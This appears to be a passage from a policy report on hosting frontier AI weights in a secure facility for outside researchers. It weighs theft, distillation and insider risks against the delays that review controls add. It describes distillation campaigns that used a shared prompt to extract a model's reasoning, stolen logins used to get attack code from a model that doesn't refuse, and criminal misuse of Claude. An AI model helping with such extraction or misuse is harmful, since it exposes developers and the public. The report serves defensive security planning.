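| 8 September 2026 | Three US government agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
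| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic | Seven Chinese companies | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone, May to July |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company made the June accusation to US senators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added together. The number of accounts also differs, with about 3,500 in the September report.

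Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from its own records. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the Alibaba-linked accounts all used the same fixed prompt to extract the model's reasoning, so Anthropic treated them as one coordinated effort. The shared prompt is good evidence that someone coordinated the accounts, but it doesn't by itself show who. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

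In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI list the models they believe each company copied. They say the companies evaded regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", and that the Chinese government was likely aware.

Some of the advisory's dates don't fit together. It lists models that it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic launched in late September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. Later updates to V3 might explain part of this, but the original R1 can't have been trained on Sonnet 4.5's outputs. The mistake is a reason to treat the detailed lists with caution, though it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

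ITPro reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' progress. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* cites experts who think distillation alone can't explain the pace, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the US lead, but that industry wants government help against distillation. The institute calls the weights "the crown jewels" and considers them more valuable than anything a competitor can learn from the outputs.

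A secure research facility does not stop a company from distilling the model through the ordinary API. Blocking suspicious accounts may not stop distillation either. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

The facility could also become a small new source of training data. If a team with an export share of 20 MB a day exported only answers of 1,000 tokens each, it could collect about 460,000 answers in three months. That is only 0.3 per cent of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, but each answer might be more useful, because approved researchers may see the full reasoning that Alibaba allegedly had to extract by trickery. This risk is another reason, besides saving export capacity,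 to keep most of the reasoning inside the facility.

A common defence against distillation, which the American agencies recommend, is to alter a model's answers subtly when the developer suspects someone of copying it. A research team that sends thousands of similar prompts could look just like a distiller, and altered answers would ruin its experiment without the team knowing. The hosting agreement should forbid this defence and rely instead on export limits and on knowing who the researchers are.

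### Stolen logins and trusted staff

A thief with a researcher's login can misuse the model without stealing it. The hacking team's account would be particularly attractive because it gives access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The thief could ask that version to write an attack program and then use it elsewhere.

Criminals have already done serious damage with ordinary access. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report of a criminal who used Claude to automate parts of an attack that may have affected at least 17 organisations. They also describe a 2025 case in which attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to take large amounts of those companies' data. A research facility would have similar weak points if it let outside tools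 log in on a researcher's behalf.

By the same formula, if each of the programme's 100 researchers has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is roughly 63 per cent. Unlike a thief with a copy of the weights, a thief with a stolen login loses access as soon as the host notices and closes the account, so it is important to detect thefts quickly.

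The host's staff are a smaller group with more power. They repair the machines, update the software and approve commands that affect the weights. If each site needed five such people, handing out copies would require 105 in total, a government-hosted copy would require ten, and remote access at the developer would require five. Hosting greatly reduces the number of trusted people, but an attacker then knows whom to bribe, blackmail or replace.

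Two-person rules and confidential computing make it harder for one administrator to copy the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend mandatory holidays and job rotation at their fourth security level. An administrator who has to alter records every morning to hide a theft will have trouble doing so while on holiday, and a colleague may notice the discrepancy.

### One target or twenty-one

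Critics can object that a central facility puts everything in one place, so an attacker who gets in may be able to steal the weights and read all 20 teams' work. The Institute for Progress notes that attackers often break into cloud companies and other shared providers to reach thousands of their customers. A research facility would also be a shared provider, and a famous one might draw attacks from states that would never target a university department.

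The usual reply is that a few sites are easier to defend than many. A small team of experts can watch one boundary continuously, whereas 20 performers would have to hire 20 teams from a limited supply. A security budget also buys more protection when it is spent in one place. If a programme divides $20 million among 20 performers, each gets $1 million. RAND's scale assumes that a serious criminal group may spend that much on a single operation, and that a standard operation by a leading state may cost up to $10 million. These sums aren't directly comparable, because attackers and defenders buy different things, but $1 million per site seems small.

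Spreading the weights across 21 sites wouldn't exhaust the leading cyber powers' capacity either, since each can run more than 100 standard operations a year according to RAND's scale. They could also try the weakest site first. Every site holds the same model, so a university's copy is as useful to a thief as the facility's.

The reply is convincing when the alternative is 20 copies of the weights, because the facility would have to be many times easier to steal from than a single performer before it lost its advantage. If the weights would otherwise stay only with the developer, the reply is weaker, because a government facility adds another place they could be stolen from.

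The objection also becomes stronger if one facility holds models from several developers. Suppose a neutral host stores five models and has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in. A single break-in could expose all five. The probability model does not capture this because it covers only whether a theft happens, not how much is taken. Such a host should keep each model in its own weight enclave with its own keys and administrators, even though this gives up some of the savings from sharing.

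Outages are a separate problem. If a central facility serving 100 researchers loses power for five days, each of them loses five days of work. If the same researchers were spread across 20 sites that each lost five days a year, the total loss would be the same, but the outages would usually happen at different times, so the other teams could keep working. A central facility may fail less often because it can afford backup power and on-call engineers, but an outage before a major conference deadline would affect everyone.

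A second live site would reduce the danger of an outage but add another place to steal from. Under the original assumptions, adding one to the developer's facility would raise the yearly theft risk from 3 to 5 per cent. An encrypted backup with no working key on site would add much less risk, though the teams would have to wait while the host brought it into service.

Sabotage is harder to notice than an outage. An intruder could change the shared model, or the tool that trains probes, so that all 20 teams get the same wrong result. If each team had its own copy, a strange result from one altered copy would stand out against the others. Checking the hash of the weights would reveal a changed model but not a fault in the software around it, so the host should also rerun a few experiments with independently written tools.

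### Arguments about a central AGI project

A similar debate concerns whether a government should put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build it.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives arguments for and against centralisation without saying whether it is a good idea. In favour, she suggests that private companies may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure. She cites RAND's finding that, without government help, they may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Against it, she warns that a central project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the current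 arrangement does. She also thinks hostile states might threaten military action or attempt sabotage as the project approached its goal.

These arguments apply only partly to a research facility. A central AGI project could reduce the number of places that hold frontier weights by replacing several competing developers, whereas a research facility would not replace any developers and would at best add no new site. But the facility would be a less provocative target, since its purpose is to study an existing model rather than to give one country a decisive lead.

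Hastings-Woodhouse recommends preparing a detailed response to weight theft in advance, and a research host should do the same. She also wants the people who estimate the chance of catastrophe to be separate from those who manage the risks. At a research facility, someone other than the host's security chief would therefore estimate the theft rate. A host has an obvious interest in reporting a low rate, so if it puts its own at 2 per cent, the agency should at least ask an outside team to try breaking in before accepting the number.

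## Measuring the cost to research

The controls that protect the weights slow researchers down and make some experiments impossible. The agency can measure the delay by following one experiment from start to finish. The experiments that the controls prevent are harder to count because they leave no record.

### Where the hours go

An experiment has five stages. The researcher writes the code, the host approves it, the job waits for free machines, the machines run it, and the host checks the output. The hours below are assumptions for a small experiment, such as training the postdoc's probe on one layer.

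| Stage | Local copy | Hosted, with manual review | Hosted, with pre-approved operations and automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Queueing | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Running | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output review | 0 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.5 | 53 | 5.25 |

With manual review, the hosted experiment takes about 15 times as long as the same experiment on a local copy. The two reviews add 48 hours, and the longer queue adds 1.5. Distance adds almost no time, since code and small results cross a network in seconds. With pre-approved operations and automatic checks, the hosted experiment takes only one and a half times as long.

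Faster machines wouldn't help much under manual review, because 51 hours would remain even if the run took no time. Slower machines wouldn't add much delay either, since confidential computing in Pour Demain's test slowed runs by up to 38 per cent when they copied activations, which would add about 45 minutes to a two-hour run.

The delay is worst when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If the postdoc needs 20 rounds to work out how the model uses her probe's pattern, the work will take 44 days under manual review, just over four days under automatic checks, and about three days with a local copy. All three figures are optimistic because they leave no time for sleep. If she can list all 20 variations in advance, she can submit them together and wait for review only once. That works for trying the same probe on several layers, but not for following up an unexpected result.

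Volkov and colleagues had no measurements to choose between their three guesses for secured rooms (20 per cent, a factor of two or a factor of ten). A remote facility with manual review could produce any of the three, depending on how long the experiment runs.

| Running time | Total with a local copy | Total with manual review | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.5 hours | 55 hours | Falls by a factor of ten |
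| 2 days | 49.5 hours | 99 hours | Falls by a factor of two |
| About 8 days | 198 hours | 247.5 hours | Falls by 20 per cent |

The legal-documents team, whose fine-tuning might run for days, would therefore complain less about review than the postdoc would. The pattern would differ again in a secured room, where researchers see results at once but have to travel to get them.

The local column also applies only to a performer with enough machines. A university group without the accelerators to run a frontier model could not use a local copy, so even a slow facility would be an improvement.

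### Delays at the American data centres

The best measurements of how secure access hinders research come from economics. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secured rooms, mostly at American universities, where approved researchers analyse confidential records from the Census Bureau and other agencies. The records stay on central servers, and researchers work with them through terminals in the room. The centres therefore closely resemble the regional terminal rooms that a highly secure AI facility might need.

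Sixteen American statistical agencies and units share one application system, which the statistics agency NCSES manages. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the review times in the first three rows below. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* gives the background check time, and another Census Bureau page gives the file preparation time.

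| Step | Usual time | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review by one agency | 53 days on average in 2025 | 84 days |
| Review by several agencies | 129 days on average in 2025 | 168 days |
| Review that also needs approval from outside the system, for example by a state government | 196 days on average since December 2022 | None |
| Background check | At least 3 to 4 months | Not stated |
| Making data files available to an approved project | About six weeks | Not stated |

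Some of these steps must happen in sequence. According to the University of Utah's *Future RDC Researcher FAQ*, a researcher can't apply for the background check until the Census Bureau has approved the project, though the check can overlap with another agency's review. At the average speed for a single agency, a newcomer would wait five to six months before starting work, or about a sixth of a three-year AI programme.

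The averages probably leave out some of the most frustrated applicants. NCSES excludes withdrawn applications from its figures, and the system automatically withdraws any application abandoned for six months. The figures also cover only the decision to admit a project. They don't include the time agencies take to check results, so they can't be used to test the 24 hours assumed above for output review.

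Sometimes the wait has no end date. In 2025, four agencies paused reviews, postponed application windows or withdrew data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six of its datasets for lack of resources, and cancelled most of the projects already using the suspended ones. The tax statistics office had approved projects in 2024 but couldn't bring the researchers on board because of a freeze on personnel work. In June 2026, NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) still carried a notice that the education statistics agency was neither accepting nor reviewing applications. The hosts had run short of staff, not suffered a security breach, and researchers had no other copy of the data.

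### Distance and who applies

Distance adds little delay to an experiment, but it can stop a researcher from starting one. The network of data centres for economists grew to 31 between 1994 and 2019. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) compared economists whose institution gained a centre in that period with similar economists elsewhere. All of them could already use the data by travelling or by working with someone who had access, yet a centre on campus raised use of the data by 116 to 118 per cent of the average.

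The economists with a new centre also published about 18 per cent more papers in leading journals. Some of them never used the data themselves, but they read the work of people who did, or worked alongside them, and took up similar questions and methods. A facility that counts only its own users would miss this benefit.

Universities with growing economics departments might have been more likely to open a centre, which would exaggerate estimates of its effect. Nagaraj and Tranchero make a good case that this isn't the main explanation. The funders wanted to spread the centres across the country, so Stanford, which is near Berkeley's centre, had to wait until 2010 for its own. The results also held when they compared empirical economists with theorists at the same university, who had less use for the data.

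Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) found in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that use of confidential data falls by more than half at a distance of 50 miles from a centre. One administrator said that an hour's commute was enough to keep a researcher from applying. Researchers with grants get round this by hiring assistants to obtain clearance and do the work in the room. More than five miles from a centre, the users are mainly people with outside funding. Of the papers that used the confidential data, 59 per cent had an author who had already published in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 38 per cent of other papers.

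A programme that requires secured terminal rooms should therefore expect its best-funded teams to do most of the experiments, and should budget for the rooms. Nagaraj and Tranchero put the cost of running a data centre at up to $185,000 a year, excluding space, and researchers whose institutions don't help fund it are usually charged $15,000 to $20,000 a year. At the $185,000 maximum, five regional rooms would cost $925,000 a year and 20 would cost $3.7 million. A room that meets the SL5 draft's rules on guards and shielding would presumably cost more.

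The Census Bureau began a remote-access pilot in 2019 and expanded it during the pandemic, but excluded tax records. The remote-access projects will publish too late to be included in the study, so it measures the effect of moving the secure room closer to researchers, not of letting them work without one. An AI host could also set access by sensitivity, letting researchers run ordinary experiments on their laptops but requiring them to use the secure room for work with helpful-only models.

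### How far records resemble weights

In both cases the host guards something it can't take back after a leak, vets the people it admits, and checks what they take away. Researchers in both fields can also give up and study something else. Economists told Nagaraj and Tranchero that foreign governments' records offer similar advantages and are easier to get. An AI researcher tired of waiting would similarly turn to an open-weight model, and the agency would then be paying for a facility that its intended users avoid.

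But AI research moves faster. An economist may spend years on one approved project, so a five-month wait is painful but bearable, and the records will still be useful afterward. A frontier model may have a successor within those five months. AI researchers also change their code more often, so a slow check on each run does more harm than a slow start.

An AI host also has some advantages over a data enclave. American law lets the Census Bureau admit researchers only if their work benefits the Bureau's own programmes, and each proposal has to show this. An AI research programme can set simpler criteria. Software can also check many AI outputs against a fixed rule, such as a maximum size for a probe, whereas deciding whether a table identifies someone in a village may take local knowledge. By default, an AI facility might take as long as data enclaves do to approve work, but a well-staffed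 one should be able to do much better.

### What AI evaluators report

Outside evaluators of AI models have less precise complaints. Several had about a week with recent models. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Evaluators with no early access have to test the public product, where usage limits may leave them with too few samples for a reliable result.

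If each round takes 53 hours, an evaluator can run three experiments one after another in a week, or 12 in the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests. With automatic checks, the evaluator could run 32 in a week. An evaluator negotiating with a developer may therefore gain more from faster review than from longer access.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer has to assign staff to supervise longer stays, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version. Withholding the model's internals makes short stays worse, because an evaluator who can't read token probabilities needs more samples, which take more time.

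Access is slow to set up because each case starts almost from scratch. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers with substantial influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the problem at first hand but would also benefit from better terms. Their complaints and those in the other paper are good evidence that these problems exist, but neither paper measures how many days the negotiations take or how much research they displace.

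Charnock and colleagues note that even with secure enclaves, everyone had to be online at the same time. That is manageable for one evaluation with three parties, but a programme with performers in several time zones would lose hours to coordination every week.

### Experiments that hosting makes hard

Research on new training methods suffers first. A team developing such a method changes the training code itself, perhaps dozens of times a week, and a pre-approved tool includes only the methods its designers thought of. If every program in the enclave had to be tested and signed, the team would probably develop its method on an open model and bring only the final version to the facility.

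Restrictions on custom low-level code hinder research more. A kernel is a small program that tells an accelerator how to carry out a calculation, and researchers write new ones to make training faster or to try unusual model designs. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their idea of allowing only pre-verified blocks of code may make software more complicated to build, but it would effectively ban research that consists of writing kernels.

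Training across several sites conflicts with the rule that keeps the weights in one building. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which each site trains separately and couriers exchange the updates on encrypted drives once a day. Researchers who study training over ordinary networks exchange updates far more often, so with daily couriers they would be testing a different method.

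An AI agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, often by browsing the web or using other software. In a network with no outside connection, it can't look anything up online. If an agent requested 500 web pages and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the run would take more than eight hours of the reviewer's time. The host can store copies of websites in the outer network, which would be enough for the hacking team's simulated targets. But a study of how agents behave on the live internet needs a real connection, and few hosts will want to provide one after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

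Access rules can keep out foreign nationals, whatever their experiments involve. At the Census Bureau's centres, non-citizens have had to show that they lived in the United States for three of the previous five years. A government laboratory with classified systems would exclude most foreign nationals. They could still send code for cleared colleagues to submit, but those colleagues would be responsible for work they may not fully understand, and students who couldn't see the results would have little part in the research.

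Published results are also harder to check, because other scientists need access to the same model. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to replaced models important for independent replication. The release rules add to the difficulty by keeping raw activations inside the facility, where another team can't freely reanalyse them. The host can store each published experiment's code, settings and model version together and let an approved outsider rerun it, though the outsider would still depend on the host for the result.

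### Remedies and their security price

The easiest remedy for the host is to have researchers practise on an open-weight model first. Suppose the postdoc does 15 of her 20 rounds on an open model, at 3.5 hours each, and the last five at the facility under manual review. The total falls from 44 days to 13. This adds almost no security risk, since the open model isn't secret. The scientific risk is that she may spend 15 rounds perfecting something that fails in her first round at the facility.

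Standing approvals save more time. The host approves a person, a tool or a set of operations once, and researchers can then run experiments within those limits without asking again. Census researchers already have a similar arrangement for approving people. They take an oath that binds them for life and, according to the University of Utah, have one background check at the start, followed by training every year. AI hosts could go further and accept one another's checks, so that a researcher cleared for one developer's model needn't start again with the next.

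A standing approval creates a security risk because it can outlast the reasons for granting it. A researcher may run into debt or change employers, and a tool may gain a feature that nobody has examined. Each approval should therefore expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the tool changes. Reviewers should also inspect a random sample of the experiments that went through automatically.

Even a few exceptions add a lot to the average time. If nine experiments in ten take the automatic route and one goes to manual review, the average is about ten hours, nearly double the time for the automatic route alone. The host should examine the recurring reasons experiments go to manual review and extend the pre-approved list where it safely can.

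Resident engineers work for the host, know its software, and help researchers write code that will pass review. They can prevent delays caused by confusion rather than caution. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison for outside evaluations, which other industries already use. An engineer who sits with the postdoc for an hour might save her two rejected submissions, or about four days. But each engineer is another insider who could leak something, and one who helps several teams could carry ideas between them. Engineers who help researchers shouldn't also have access to the weights file or approve code they helped write.

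Service targets give the host a deadline for each review. The American agencies have limits of 12 and 24 weeks for applications, but a suitable limit for an AI experiment would be closer to four working hours. Most of the assumed 24 hours is spent waiting. If checking the code and output takes half an hour, and 100 researchers each submit one experiment a day, the reviewers have 50 hours of work a day. Eight people working seven hours each could just manage this, though a queue would build up on busy days. Ten or 12 would keep the wait short.

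Review deadlines may lead hurried reviewers to approve something they shouldn't. A missed deadline should never count as approval. Instead, the experiment should go to a more senior reviewer, and the researcher should get an explanation. Reviewers also need to be able to pause the deadline when a submission is incomplete, but the host should report how often they do this, because pausing is an easy way to appear to meet a target without reviewing any faster.

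### What a host should publish

NCSES already publishes application numbers, review times and approval rates, and agencies that paused their reviews had to notify applicants and put a notice on the shared website. A host for AI research should publish similar figures every quarter, with enough detail for performers to see where their time goes:

- the median time for each of the five stages, and the time within which 90 per cent of experiments finish it
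- the time from a new team's application to its first result, including contracts and background checks
- the share of experiments that go to manual review, and the shares that reviewers return or refuse, with the reasons
- withdrawn and abandoned applications, which the American averages leave out
- computing time promised and delivered, and hours lost to outages or pauses
- users by type of institution, career stage and distance from the nearest secured room
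- the number of published results that an independent team has tried to rerun, and how many of those attempts succeeded.

Reporting only the median wait could hide serious delays. If nine in ten experiments pass automatically, the median will look excellent even if the team running the tenth waits for days, and that team may be the one trying something new.

The host can't count experiments that researchers never proposed, so the agency should ask the performers once a year what they gave up and why. Their answers will be incomplete, and some performers will blame the facility for projects that would have failed anyway. But if six of the 20 performers say they moved the same kind of experiment to an open model, the host will know which operation to add next.

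The host should publish these figures alongside security figures, such as how many results it later decided it should not have released. Publishing only its speed would give it a reason to approve requests without careful review, while publishing only its incidents would give it a reason to refuse everything.
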